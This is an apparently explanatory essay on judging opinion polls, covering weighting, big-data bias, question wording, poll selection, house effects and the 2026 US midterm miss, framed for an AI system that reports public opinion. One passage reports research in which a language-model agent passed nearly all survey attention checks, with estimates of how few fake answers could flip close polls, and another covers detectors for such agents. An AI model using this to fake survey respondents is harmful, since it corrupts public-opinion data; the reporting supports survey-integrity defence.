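Weighting is the usual remedy for nonresponse, and a small example shows when it works. A population consists of two age groups of equal size. Among the young 70% support a policy, among the old 30% do, and true support is therefore 50%. A pollster invites 100,000 people from each group. The young respond at a rate of 2%, which yields 2,000 answers, 1,400 of them from supporters. The old respond at 4%, which yields 4,000 answers, 1,200 from supporters. The raw result is

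$$\frac{1400 + 1200}{2000 + 4000} = 43.3\%.$$

The formula gives the same answer. The mean response chance is 0.03, the covariance is $-0.002$, and the bias is $-0.002/0.03$, or −6.7 points.

The pollster knows from the census that the two groups are equally large, so she counts each young respondent twice. This gives 2,800 young supporters and 1,200 old ones out of a weighted total of 8,000, so estimated support is 50%. The correction works because, within each age group, supporters and opponents were equally likely to respond.

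Now suppose that supporters in each group are also 1.2 times as likely to respond as opponents, perhaps because they care more about the policy. Support among the young respondents becomes

$$\frac{0.7 \times 1.2}{0.7 \times 1.2 + 0.3} = 73.7\%,$$

and among the old respondents, by the same calculation, 34.0%. Weighting the groups equally gives 53.8%, almost four points too high. It gives 53.8% with 600 respondents or with six million. With 6,000, the margin of error is about 1.3 points, so the pollster would publish a range that excludes the truth.

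The behaviour behind this error is hard to notice. If young people still respond at 2% overall, about 2.1% of young supporters and about 1.75% of young opponents answer. After weighting, the sample has exactly the right age mix and shows no sign of a problem.

*How many federal employees are not satisfied?* (2025) distinguishes two ways that bias can arise from who responds to a poll. If a factor such as age influences both people's opinions and whether they respond, weighting by that factor removes the bias. If the opinion itself affects whether people respond, as when employees' satisfaction determines whether they fill in a staff survey, weighting can fail or even add bias. The paper recommends modelling when responses arrive, which can expose bias that weighting misses. This requires the pollster's raw data, so an AI system that has only the published poll can't do it.

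Under "Weighting," Pew explains that each panel member starts with a weight that reflects their probability of being recruited. Pew adjusts these weights so that the panel matches known population figures, then adjusts them again for the people who completed this survey. It also trims the weights at the 1st and 99th percentiles to limit how much any one person can count. The most useful part of the section is the table of characteristics used in weighting, because weighting corrects only for those characteristics and anything correlated with them.

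Weighting also reduces precision. A simple random sample of 3,554 people would have a margin of error of about 1.6 points, but Pew reports 1.9 because its calculation accounts for the weights. A simple random sample of roughly 2,700 would have the same margin. If a pollster's stated margin exactly matches the formula for a simple random sample, the pollster has probably ignored this loss of precision.

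### Why a very large sample can still be wrong

A system choosing between two polls might reasonably prefer the one with 250,000 respondents to the one with 1,000. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed why this can be a serious mistake. The argument begins from the same covariance, but replaces each person's chance of responding with what actually happened. Let $R_i$ be 1 if person $i$'s answer is in the data and 0 if not. With $n$ answers from a population of $N$, the average of $R$ is $f = n/N$ and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, so the error of the sample average is

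$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R, y)}{f} = \frac{\rho\,\sqrt{f(1-f)}\;\sigma}{f} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of opinion in the population, which is 0.5 when people divide evenly. Meng uses the term "data defect correlation" for $\rho$, the correlation between being in the data and holding the opinion. The identity follows from algebra alone, so it holds however the sample arose, provided that people's recorded answers are true.

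Take a population of 250 million adults, a sample of 250,000, an evenly divided question and a correlation of 0.005. The error is

$$0.005 \times \sqrt{\frac{250{,}000{,}000 - 250{,}000}{250{,}000}} \times 0.5 = 0.005 \times 31.6 \times 0.5 = 0.079,$$

or 7.9 points. The standard error of a simple random sample of $m$ people on this question is $0.5/\sqrt{m}$, which equals 0.079 when $m$ is about 40. The 250,000 answers are therefore worth about as much as 40 from people drawn at random. The conventional margin of error for the big sample would be 0.2 points.

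A correlation of 0.005 is not negligible in this setting. Only one adult in a thousand is in the sample, so even a strong pattern in who takes part produces only a small correlation across the whole population. Here, this correlation means supporters are nearly 1.4 times as likely as opponents to take part. Under random sampling, the correlation would typically be around $1/\sqrt{N}$, or 0.00006.

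Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 for reported support for Trump in a large academic survey of the 2016 election. With a correlation of that size, 2.3 million responses (about 1% of eligible US voters) would be as accurate as a random sample of 400. The negative sign means that Trump's supporters were less likely to appear in the data, or at least to be recorded as his supporters.

Applying the identity to a real poll requires knowing the true answer, which researchers almost never do for opinions but did for vaccination. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with official US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counts of adults who had received a first COVID-19 dose.

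| | Delphi-Facebook | Census Household Pulse | Axios-Ipsos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical sample | 250,000 a week | 75,000 a wave | 1,000 a wave |
| People the survey could invite | Active Facebook users | Households for which the Census Bureau had a mobile number or email, about 81% of its address list | Members of a panel recruited by post, with internet access and tablets for those who lacked them |
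| Main weighting characteristics | Age, gender, state | Age, sex, state, education, race, household size | Age, gender, race, education, region, income, party |
| Error by mid-May 2021 | 17 points | 14 points | 4.2 points |

The 95% ranges from Axios-Ipsos contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. The ranges from Delphi-Facebook were too narrow to see on a chart and far from the official figure. By Meng's method, Delphi-Facebook's weekly sample of about 250,000 responses was only as informative as a random sample of fewer than 10 in April 2021.

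Weighting is part of the explanation. Even after weighting, adults with only a high-school education made up 21% of the Delphi-Facebook sample, compared with 39% of the population, and the surveys found that people without a degree were less likely to have had a dose. But the Household Pulse weighted by education and race, matched the population on both, and was still 14 points off, which looks much like the 53.8% example. Comparing its response rate with Pew's would not have revealed the problem either. *Reasons for COVID-19 Non-Vaccination from 2021 to 2023* puts the Pulse's rate at 7.4% for the wave of late April and early May 2021, more than double Pew's cumulative 3%.

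Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one Axios-Ipsos wave using only age and gender. Its error grew by one point, to an overestimate of two points, while Delphi-Facebook was 11 points too high at the time. Most of Axios-Ipsos's advantage must therefore have come from something other than the extra weighting variables, most likely careful recruitment. A small sample doesn't make a survey accurate, though. Two of the three other small or medium-sized online surveys the researchers examined also missed the official figure.

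In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) of the Delphi-Facebook team replied to an earlier version of the paper. They conceded that their survey had overestimated vaccination, but argued that they had built it to detect sudden changes and compare places. A roughly constant bias does little harm to either use. The survey ranked the states poorly by vaccination rate on 27 March 2021, the date their critics had chosen, when most adults weren't yet eligible and the states barely differed. By early May, its rank correlation with the CDC figures had reached 0.8. Even on the March date, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states as well, far more than the 20 that the earlier version of the critique had judged the survey to be worth. They also objected that the data defect correlation is hard to interpret when respondents misreport, because it then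 combines the effects of wrong answers and a skewed sample.

The reply is convincing on rankings, and the final version of the critique also reports that the rankings improved by May. It is less convincing on change over time. Reinhart and Tibshirani show that in nearly every state the survey's estimates rose when official figures rose. But a rank correlation captures the direction of change, not its size. Bradley and colleagues found that both big surveys exaggerated how fast vaccination was increasing. They also note that the Delphi-Facebook team had published overall estimates of uptake, despite warning others to treat such figures with caution.

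An opinion feed can sensibly use a survey like this to show which regions are ahead or whether a figure is rising, but it should take the level of support from a poll with a better-recruited sample. A system that changed its behavior whenever support passed some threshold would be relying on the level, which the large surveys measured least accurately.

### What the pollster asked

Pew's methodology statement contains little about question wording beyond a caution that it can introduce error or bias. The report links to a separate document with the questions, and a system has to open it to complete the check. The answer options need as much attention as the question. In the July survey, 24% rated the economy excellent or good, 41% called it "only fair" and 35% called it poor. Pew described these views as negative, but someone who combined the first two groups could report that 65% think the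 economy is at least fair.

Pollsters measure the effect of wording with a split-sample experiment, in which they randomly divide respondents into two halves and ask each half a different version of the question. The halves differ only by chance, so a large gap between their answers must come from the question. *Three in Four Americans Support Euthanasia* (Moore, 2005) reports a split-sample experiment that the American polling firm Gallup ran by telephone in May 2005. Gallup asked 516 adults whether, when a disease can't be cured, the law should let doctors "end the patient's life by some painless means" if the patient and family request it, and 75% said yes. It asked another 489 whether the law should let doctors "assist the patient to commit suicide" if the patient requests it, and 58% said yes. The gap was 17 points, whereas chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about six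 points with half-samples of this size.

Moore attributes the gap to the word "suicide". That word probably explains a large part of it, but the questions also differed in other ways. The second version described the patient as living in severe pain, which might be expected to raise support, and left out the family's request. The acts were different too. In one question the doctor ends the patient's life, and in the other the patient does so with help. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause of the gap, but it shows how much a result can change between two questions that a headline might treat as the same.

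Wording also changed the comparison between groups. Support was 14 points higher among Democrats than Republicans on the first version (79% to 65%), but only five points higher on the second (57% to 52%). Among evangelical Christians, support fell from 61% to 32%. These subgroups are small, so the exact figures are uncertain, but an AI system asked whether the issue divides the parties could give a different answer depending on which half of the poll it used.

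The effect of wording also changes over time. Gallup found only minor differences in 2001 and 2004, and when it split its sample between the two questions again in May 2024, the gap was only five points (Gallup, 2024). Aleteia's *Gallup finds high support for euthanasia in US* (2024) gives the figures as 71% and 66%. Subtracting 17 points from a poll that avoids the word "suicide" therefore does not reliably correct it. It is safer to report the figure with the wording of the question.

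Information given before a question can also affect the answers. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British body that studies ethical questions in medicine, asked about 2,000 people what they understood by "assisted dying". In *Exploring public views on assisted dying* (2024), 37% described helping someone to die or giving dying patients lethal drugs, while 15% mentioned relieving symptoms, which is different. A pollster can reduce such confusion by explaining the term first. Ipsos did this for *Assisted dying polling* (2026), which surveyed 1,111 UK adults aged 18 to 75 in March 2026 and found that 65% supported passing the bill into law. That figure describes people who had just read Ipsos' explanation. It may be better evidence of what people think of the bill itself, but it depends on how even-handed the explanation was. The chart of results mentions the explanation only in a footnote,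 which a system extracting the percentage could easily drop.

### Whether the respondents were real people

Online surveys have long attracted people who click through at random for the payment, and simple programs that do the same. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) reports under "Data quality checks" that researchers looked for people who left very many questions blank or always chose the first or last answer, and removed two respondents. The recruitment method probably protects the survey more than these checks do, because someone who wanted to take part a hundred times would need to receive a hundred letters at randomly drawn addresses. A footnote adds that the panel doesn't use routers, software that passes people from one survey to another.

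Language models have made the problem worse because they can produce careful and consistent answers. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that completed surveys as an invented person. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, which pollsters insert to catch careless respondents and bots. Westwood also calculated that 10 to 52 fake responses would have been enough to change which candidate led in each of seven national polls before the 2024 presidential election.

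Those numbers are small because the polls were close. In a poll of 1,500 people, a candidate with a one-point lead is ahead by only 15 respondents, so 16 fake respondents who back the other candidate can reverse the order. Most findings are harder to change. If 65% of 1,000 people support assisted dying, adding 52 fake opponents lowers the figure to about 62%, and lowering it to 50% would take 300.

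Five survey researchers have disputed how much Westwood's result shows. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a person who uses a chatbot to help with answers, an agent that completes a survey after someone gives it the link, and an agent that operates inside a managed panel with no human involved. The last kind of agent would have to build up a credible account history and get past checks on devices and on unusual patterns across many surveys. They argue that Westwood demonstrated only that an agent can complete a survey when given the link. They also object that nobody else can test the central claims because Westwood withheld the code, though publishing it could help people fake survey responses. One of the five works for Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants, and another used to advise it. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*,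 which had published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply in May 2026, and the researchers released it themselves.

The distinction is a good one, but it leaves open how many AI agents are actually taking surveys. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study led by Andrew Gordon of Prolific, another co-author of the reply, recruited 5,200 respondents through 10 platforms and ran an automated check for agents. The check flagged between 11% and 16% of respondents on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and 1% or fewer on every other platform. Most of the flagged responses were poor and looked more like those of older bots than of language models. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that when the researchers had three real chatbots take the survey, the chatbots beat the human respondents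 on nearly all measures of quality.

Prolific funded the study and built the detector. In a trial, it correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by five AI systems and all 124 completed by people. Even with a perfect score on 125 surveys, the detector could miss 2% of such agents, and the result doesn't show how it would perform against an agent designed to evade it. Westwood, who had declined an invitation to collaborate, told Retraction Watch that the claims can't be verified because outside researchers have no access to the tool. The study also recruited only people with high approval ratings for earlier work, so its samples were probably cleaner than average.

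*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reported much higher numbers than the first study. It used its own detection tests on seven platforms, and between 6% and 41% of participants failed them, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. The two studies may have measured different things. Someone at home with a chatbot open in another window might fail a test for AI, while a person in front of a researcher has no such help.

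Evidence that people use chatbots to answer surveys is stronger than evidence that AI agents are replacing them as respondents. In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), one laboratory reports that up to 45% of submissions had evidently passed through a language model. Some contained phrases such as "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". The paper also cites an experiment in which up to 24% of workers on an online task used a language model after the researchers had asked them not to. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts reported use at close to a third in writing-heavy tasks, and warns that the resulting answers can look human while reflecting the model's tendencies. Most opinion polls are less exposed because ticking a box is quicker than consulting a chatbot, but summaries of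 open-ended answers deserve more suspicion.

Gordon's team found that human carelessness was a bigger problem than AI. Answers were best on platforms that maintain their own pool of participants, worse on those that mix their own participants with outsiders, and worst on marketplaces that pass on people from many suppliers. These differences were several times larger than any effect of AI agents or of people using chatbots. Prolific runs its own pool and so benefits from this conclusion, but Natalia Pinzón, an outside researcher who has studied online survey integrity, called the work rigorous and agreed that human fraud and poor answers are still the larger problem.

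For an opt-in panel poll, the methodology statement should name the supplier and describe how the pollster verified and removed respondents. If it does neither, a narrow lead is weak evidence of who is ahead, though a few per cent of fake answers would probably not overturn a two-to-one majority. How long AI agents will stay rare is uncertain. Gordon told Retraction Watch in April 2026 that the situation was changing too quickly to predict even a couple of months ahead.

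## Choosing which polls to include and combining them

A poll can pass every check on its sample, weighting and wording and still mislead if it was chosen for the opinion feed because its result was unusual. Suppose support for a policy holds steady at 65% while twenty pollsters each interview about 1,000 people. Chance alone gives their results a standard deviation (roughly, the typical size of an error) of about 1.5 points. On average, the highest of the twenty results will be almost 68% and the lowest just over 62%. Someone who sees only those two polls, in that order, will conclude that support has dropped by nearly six points.

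### Why a search returns the polls that made news

Web search can over-represent surprising polls because more pages cover them. A poll that finds no change may appear only as a table on the pollster's website, while dozens of outlets report a record low.

To measure how journalists select polls, researchers need a list that includes the polls nobody reported. Larsen and Fazekas compiled one for Denmark in *Transforming Stability into Change* (2020), with help from polling firms and media outlets. It covers all 487 polls of voting intention that eight firms ran between the 2011 election and the 2015 campaign. They searched the output of nine newspapers and two broadcasters for articles published within six days of each poll, and found 4,147. Assistants coded 500 articles by hand, and a program trained on their work classified the rest.

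In 82% of the polls, no party's support differed significantly from its level in the same firm's previous poll. Some of the significant changes in the other 18% were probably due to chance, because the researchers tested eight parties each time. Yet 58% of the articles had a headline about a party or bloc gaining or losing support, and 86% didn't mention statistical uncertainty.

Journalists ignored 75 of the polls and wrote 131 articles about one, which put the prime minister's party at a record low of 16.9%. Larsen and Fazekas scored each poll's change by adding up the parties' gains and losses and halving the total. They estimate that a poll one standard deviation above the average score attracted 9.4 articles, compared with 5.7 for a poll one standard deviation below it. That is 1.65 times as many, though they call it close to twice. The pattern was the same among polls with no significant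 changes, so noise was enough to attract coverage. Articles about polls with larger changes were also less likely to mention the margin of error and more likely to quote politicians.

Denmark's press is fairly neutral and the period included no national election campaign, so partisanship and election excitement can't explain much of the distortion. The researchers suspect that partisan outlets could make it worse. In a later book, they found similar patterns in Britain, according to Copenhagen Business School's *Zoltán Fazekas publishes new book* (2021). In Sweden, the media researcher Per Oleskog Tryggvason reviewed three newspapers' reports on their own polls. In half the cases where a journalist offered a reason for a party's rise or fall, the change was too small to need one, according to the science news service idw.

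Polls cited in the media also seem to make people's values look less stable than they are. Guenther's *Excess Media Volatility* cites research on nine datasets that followed the same people over time. Their attitudes to immigration barely changed, even through economic and political shocks. Guenther thinks many people believe otherwise because of these polls.

None of these studies tested an AI system, so applying them to an opinion feed is an inference. A system that reads ten articles may be reading about one poll ten times, and the polls it finds are likely to be more dramatic than the ones it misses. It would do better to start from a pollster's archive or the database behind a polling average, and to count each poll once however many articles cover it. It should also compare a poll with the same firm's previous one, as Larsen and Fazekas did, since two firms' results can differ even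 when opinion has not changed.

### Setting an inclusion rule

An inclusion rule states which polls count towards an answer. The operator should set the rule before looking at any results, because someone who has already seen them can pick a rule that gives the answer they want.

The right date window depends on how quickly opinion moves. *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026) uses polls from the last three weeks of a campaign. For assisted dying, three weeks would often include no polls, and a year is probably reasonable unless something happens to change people's minds. A long window includes more polls, but it is most misleading just after a real shift in opinion, which is also when users are most likely to ask.

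Admitting only probability samples would keep out most bogus respondents, but it could leave very few polls to average. Dimock (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, written for Pew, notes that the cost of high-quality polling has risen fast and that some states and localities have no reliable polls. Dimock accepts that some opt-in pollsters have decent records, but their methods are often so opaque that outsiders can't tell whether those records come from good modelling or educated guesswork. A system could include both probability and opt-in polls and report them separately when they disagree.

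A transparency rule admits only polls that publish their question, dates, sponsor, sample and weighting. The rule is easy to apply, and without this information a system can't check a poll at all. But a pollster can be open about a bad method, and a strict rule excludes a lot of evidence. *Total Recall Bias*, a study by Nuttycombe, Foley and Kersting for the election group State Navigate, found that only about half of the polls from September and October 2026 let readers see how respondents remembered voting in 2024, a detail that turned out to matter in that November's midterm elections.

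A minimum quality standard usually relies on a firm's past accuracy. For example, *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026), a *Newsweek* analysis, compared final polls in six close Senate races with the results. It included only firms that had polled at least four of the races and had a grade of C or better from VoteHub, which scores pollsters.

| Pollster | VoteHub grade | Races polled | Average error in the lead (points) |
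|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*/Siena | A | 6 | 2.10 |
| AtlasIntel | B | 6 | 2.42 |
| YouGov | B | 5 | 3.98 |
| InsiderAdvantage | A | 4 | 4.88 |
| Emerson | B | 4 | 7.15 |

The two firms with A grades came first and fourth. The comparison is rough because the firms polled different sets of races and some of InsiderAdvantage's final polls were weeks old by election day. Still, a good grade was a poor predictor of accuracy this time. A firm's record may also not carry over to other kinds of poll. In PBS's *Why primary polls appear to be so inaccurate this year*, Courtney Kennedy of Ipsos says polls of primary elections, where parties choose their candidates, have about three times the error of rigorous national polls. A firm's election record may be even less informative about its accuracy on questions of values. A quality standard is most useful for excluding firms with no record and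 no published method.

The sponsor matters because it can influence a poll's wording, as in the Right to Life UK poll on assisted dying, and can decide whether to publish the poll at all. If a campaign commissions five honest polls, each with an independent random error of three points, and releases only the most favourable, the published result will be about 3.5 points too favourable on average. Readers could not detect this from the poll's methodology statement.

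Somebody pays for every poll, so a system cannot exclude all sponsored polls. Excluding those paid for by parties and campaign groups is more reasonable, but in some places few others exist. Stevenson left out House races partly because campaigns sponsor so many of the polls. *Will Republican Pollsters Try to Skew the Final Averages?* (Scher, 2026) found in late October that Republican-affiliated pollsters dominated the polling in some Senate races but had not skewed the averages. It is therefore more important to label partisan polls and compare them with independent ones than to exclude them. If leaving them out noticeably changes an average, the system should report both figures.

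For assisted dying, a workable rule might be to include every poll of British adults from the past year that publishes its exact question, sponsor and method, list polls by campaign groups on either side separately, and average only those that asked about the same thing. "Legalisation in principle" and "passing this bill" are different questions, so averaging their results would not measure support for either.

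Many subjects have no polls because nobody has paid for one. A system can then say that it found no poll on the question, give the result of the closest question polled, and explain how the two differ. It shouldn't treat the absence of polls as a sign that people don't care, since residents of a town may feel strongly about a new data centre even if no pollster has called them.

### Averaging and house effects

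Averaging several polls reduces the influence of any one sample or any one firm's methods. A firm's methods can produce a house effect, a consistent tendency for its results to differ from other firms' results in one direction. House effects come from choices such as how a firm recruits and weights respondents and whether it offers a "don't know" option.

House effects can make opinion appear to move when it hasn't. Suppose one firm always finds 67% support for a policy and two others always find 62%. In a month when all three publish, the average is 63.7%. If the first firm doesn't publish the next month, the average falls to 62%. To prevent this, analysts estimate how far each firm usually differs from the others on the same question at about the same time, and subtract the difference.

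This correction makes trends more reliable but doesn't show which firm is right. It moves every firm's results towards the industry average, even when a firm differs from the average because its method is better. In 2026, AtlasIntel's final national poll had the Democrats 14.1 points ahead in the House vote, while the average lead was about nine. The Democrats won the vote by about 14. An analyst who removed AtlasIntel's whole difference from the average as a house effect would have made one of the most accurate polls of the election about five points too low.

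### Why averaging leaves some error in place

Some errors are common to nearly all pollsters, who weight to the same census figures, use similar methods and struggle to reach the same people. To see how much this matters, write firm $j$'s result as

$$x_j = \theta + s + h_j + e_j,$$

where $\theta$ is true support, $s$ is the error that every firm shares, $h_j$ is the firm's house effect and $e_j$ is its sampling error. For illustration, let these errors have standard deviations of 3, 2 and 1.5 points and be independent of one another. Independent errors combine by adding their squares, so the typical error of one poll is

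$$\sqrt{3^2 + 2^2 + 1.5^2} = \sqrt{15.25} \approx 3.9 \text{ points}.$$

If $n$ firms each contribute one poll, averaging divides the squares of the house effects and sampling errors by $n$. It leaves the shared error alone, because $s$ is the same in every poll:

$$\sqrt{3^2 + \frac{2^2 + 1.5^2}{n}}.$$

| Evidence | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|
| One poll | 3.9 |
| Five polls from five firms | 3.2 |
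| Twenty polls from twenty firms | 3.1 |
| Twenty polls from one firm | 3.6 |
| Any number of polls from any number of firms | At least 3.0 |

The true error of the average is more than three times the 0.9 points (3.9 divided by the square root of 20) that would be expected if all the errors were independent. Most of the benefit of averaging comes from the first few firms, so a system gains little by searching for a fifteenth.

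The row for twenty polls from one firm describes a system that relies on a single pollster's connector. More data from that firm reduces the sampling error but not the firm's house effect, which the system can't detect without other firms' polls for comparison. In the Kansas Senate race, which the Democrat won by a little over five points, the final polls ranged from a seven-point Democratic lead (AtlasIntel) to a one-point Republican lead (InsiderAdvantage). YouGov, which sells a connector, had the Democrat one point ahead, while the *New York Times*/Siena poll had the Democrat five points ahead, which was almost exactly right. The average of the four, a three-point Democratic lead, was less accurate than the best poll and more accurate than the worst, but nobody knew beforehand which polls those would be.

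A single-firm connector is better suited to tracking change. If the firm keeps its question and method the same, its house effect largely cancels when a system subtracts one month's figure from the next.

In recent American elections, polls have often erred in the same direction. Pew Research Center found that polls in 12 battleground states overstated the Democratic lead by about four points on average in 2020. Brookings' *The polls underestimated Trump's support again* reports that the final 2024 averages underestimated Trump in all seven swing states, by 2.6 points on average. Forecasters allow for this shared error. FiftyPlusOne, a polling site that Morris co-founded, uses research on correlated polling errors in its election model, so a miss in one state makes a similar miss elsewhere more likely in the model.

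### The miss in the 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 are the most recent large test. In generic-ballot polls, which ask people across the country which party they would support for the House, the Democrats led by about nine points in the final three weeks. By mid-November they were on course to win by about 14.

Morris also found that Democrats beat their polling averages by 3.5 points on average across the generic ballot and the Senate, House and governor races with nearly complete counts. They did better than the polls in 18 of 22 Senate races, with misses of nine or ten points in Georgia, Texas and North Carolina. *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* (Stevenson, 2026) used early counts and a different set of averages, and found two races in which Republicans narrowly led the average but Democrats won, for governor of Texas and senator from South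 Carolina.

Analysts disagree about how bad this was. Kellner (2026), in *Where America's pollsters got the mid-terms wrong*, calls the five-point gap in the national House vote the largest in any presidential or midterm election this century. Morris ranks 2026 as the fourth-largest miss since 1998, behind 2020, 1998 and 2016, and puts the typical miss at 2.8 points. Kellner uses one national figure, which was unusually far off, while Morris averages over many contests. Both agree that chance can't explain the miss. A five-point error in the lead means an error of about 2.5 points in each party's share, which could be bad luck in one poll but not in an average of more than 20.

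In Pew's initial assessment, *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*, Keeter (2026) compared three sets of polling averages with unofficial counts in 27 Senate and governor races and in the House vote. Keeter concludes that the polls got the direction of the election right but generally understated the Democrats' advantage. Polls had also consistently recorded voters' dissatisfaction with Trump and Democrats' greater enthusiasm. An AI system that reported in October that the country had turned against the president's party would have been correct, even though its figures for the Democrats' advantage would generally have been too low.

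Correcting for the previous error would have made the forecast worse. Political Wire's *The Polls Found a New Way to Be Wrong* (2026) quotes Marc Novicoff of *The Atlantic*, who recalls that polls had underestimated Trump by about three points in both 2016 and 2024, and that many Democrats expected the same error again. An AI system that therefore took three points off the Democrats' lead would have predicted a lead of six points and missed by eight instead of five. Past errors show how large a shared polling error can be, but they don't reliably predict its direction.

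### Turnout or nonresponse

In 2024 about 210 million Americans were registered to vote but 152 million voted, according to FiftyPlusOne's *An updated generic ballot polling average for the election cycle*. Pollsters therefore use a likely-voter model to decide which respondents to count, or how much weight to give each, based on what people say about their plans to vote, whether they have voted before, or both.

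A poll with a perfect sample can still be wrong if the pollster misjudges who will vote. Suppose regular voters favour the Democrats by six points and occasional voters favour them by 30. If occasional voters make up 30% of those who turn out, the Democrats win by 13.2 points. A pollster who expects them to make up 15% will publish a lead of 9.6 points, even if every respondent told the truth.

Morris argues that this kind of error explains most of the 2026 miss, and that the models that relied most on people's past voting were the most wrong. In the previous five election cycles, likely voters had typically leaned more Republican than registered voters or all adults. But *Likely voters lean more Democratic for November's midterms* (2026), from Morris's own publication, Strength In Numbers, reported in July that this pattern had reversed.

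The main evidence comes from tests on Morris's own polls. Morris reasons that if Democrats had been less willing to respond, the samples should have looked too Republican even after weighting. The polls weighted all adults so that their recalled 2024 votes matched Trump's actual 1.5-point win. Among respondents who said they would definitely vote in 2026, Harris voters outnumbered Trump voters by 5.2 points. The Voter Poll, a large survey of people who voted, put the same gap at about five points. The definite voters in Morris's polls favoured the Democrats by 15.2 points in September and October, close to the result.

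Morris also checked whether the polls had reached the right kinds of Trump and Harris voters. In Morris's final poll, 9% of Trump voters who were certain to vote backed the Democrats for the House, compared with 7% in The Voter Poll. Harris voters favoured the Democrats by 97% to 2% in both polls. People who hadn't voted in 2024 favoured the Democrats by 70% to 22% in Morris's poll and by 71% to 25% in The Voter Poll.

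This is good evidence that a careful pollster could reach a representative sample in 2026, but weaker evidence about other pollsters. Morris's final poll had the Democrats ahead by 12, so it was better than average, and the match doesn't show whom other firms reached. The Voter Poll is also a survey, so the match wouldn't reveal an error common to both. Morris acknowledges that the test based on recalled votes would miss nonresponse by Trump voters who had switched sides. The comparison of how many switched partly addresses this concern.

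Kellner thinks pollsters misjudged particular groups. A *New York Times* analysis of 25,000 voters gave the Democrats a 41-point lead among people under 30, while the main polls that published an age breakdown had found a lead of about 20. Kellner attributes roughly half of the national error to this gap. The arithmetic is plausible, since an error of 21 points among one voter in eight would move the national lead by 2.6 points. Polls also found a Democratic lead of around 65 points among black voters and 20 among Asian voters, while the *Times* analysis found leads of 80 and 30. These gaps would help explain the large misses in Texas and the Carolinas, which have large Hispanic or black populations. Kellner advises pollsters to closely examine how they recruit young people to their panels.

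Either nonresponse bias or likely-voter screening could explain the age gap. A pollster may have recruited too few young people of the kind who swung to the Democrats, or may have interviewed them and then classed them as unlikely to vote. Telling these apart would require comparing the young people in the full sample with those in the final likely-voter figures. Fake respondents might also have contributed, because Dimock notes that they particularly affect estimates for young people and Hispanic adults.

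Keeter observed that Democratic supporters were more likely than Republicans to take pre-election surveys, which complicates the nonresponse explanation. Unweighted samples would have tended to be too Democratic, so pollsters had good reason to correct for this by weighting. But if the enthusiasm that led Democrats to answer surveys also led them to vote, the weighting removed some real information about turnout. This is a conjecture, though it fits both Keeter's observation and Morris's account.

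Weighting by past vote may have added its own error. Nearly 70% of national polls in 2024 weighted by party or past vote (Kennedy, 2026, *Weighting Polls on Party Affiliation and Past Vote*, cited in Rothschild, 2026, *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*). Nuttycombe and colleagues had warned before the election that some disillusioned Trump voters no longer reported having voted for him. If 100 people split evenly in 2024, and one Trump voter now backs the Democrats and claims to have voted for Harris, the Democrats truly lead 51 to 49. A pollster who weights the recalled votes back to 50–50 will report a tie and understate the Democratic lead by two points.

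Nuttycombe and colleagues estimated this effect at one to two points in a typical poll. They used data from Morris's polls, among others, and Morris sat on their polling committee, so the two analyses aren't independent. Morris and Nir (2026), in *How the polls underestimated the Democrats*, still defend weighting by past vote, but the result depends heavily on which group a pollster weights. Morris weighted all adults to match the 2024 result and let the likely voters among them differ from it. A pollster who weighted only likely voters to match 2024 would have assumed away the change in turnout that determined the size of the victory.

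So far, the evidence best supports turnout as the main cause of the polling error, at least for the better polls. It is still unclear how much nonresponse added, especially among young and non-white people in cheap opt-in samples. States' official records of who voted should help settle this, because pollsters can match them to the people they interviewed.

### What an election miss means for polls on values

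If Morris is right, most of the 2026 error wouldn't arise in a poll of all adults on assisted dying, because the pollster doesn't have to guess who will vote. Dimock similarly says that surveys are well suited to measuring beliefs and attitudes, but that predicting turnout is always imperfect because people tend to report what they hope to do.

If Kellner is right that the young and non-white people on panels don't represent their groups, the problem carries over to any question on which panel members differ from the rest of their group. Polls on values may also have errors that election polls don't. A pollster who gets an election wrong finds out within days and has a commercial reason to fix the method. Nobody counts how many people actually support assisted dying, so an error shared by pollsters could persist for decades. Weighting by past vote helps only to the extent that opinions on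 the subject follow party lines. Question wording can affect results more than any of these problems, as it did in Gallup's 2005 experiment on euthanasia.

Election misses suggest roughly how large the error shared across polls might be. The 2026 error in the national lead amounted to about 2.5 points in each party's share. If polls on assisted dying shared an error of about that size, an average of 65% support would still mean a clear majority, but an average of 52% would not. The true error could well be larger. This suggests that a system that adjusted its conduct to public opinion should not change it when an average moves from 49% to 51%, however many polls the average includes.

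### Betting prices and simulated respondents

Users and AI systems may turn to quicker substitutes for polls, such as the price on a prediction market like Polymarket or Kalshi, where people bet on events. If a contract that pays a dollar when a candidate wins trades at 74 cents, the price implies about a 74% chance of winning, not that 74% of people support the candidate. If a polling average gives a candidate 52% of a two-way vote and has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3.1 points, the chance that true support is above half is also about 74%. The same polls therefore produce both the 52% and the 74%, and a careless writer could report either as "support".

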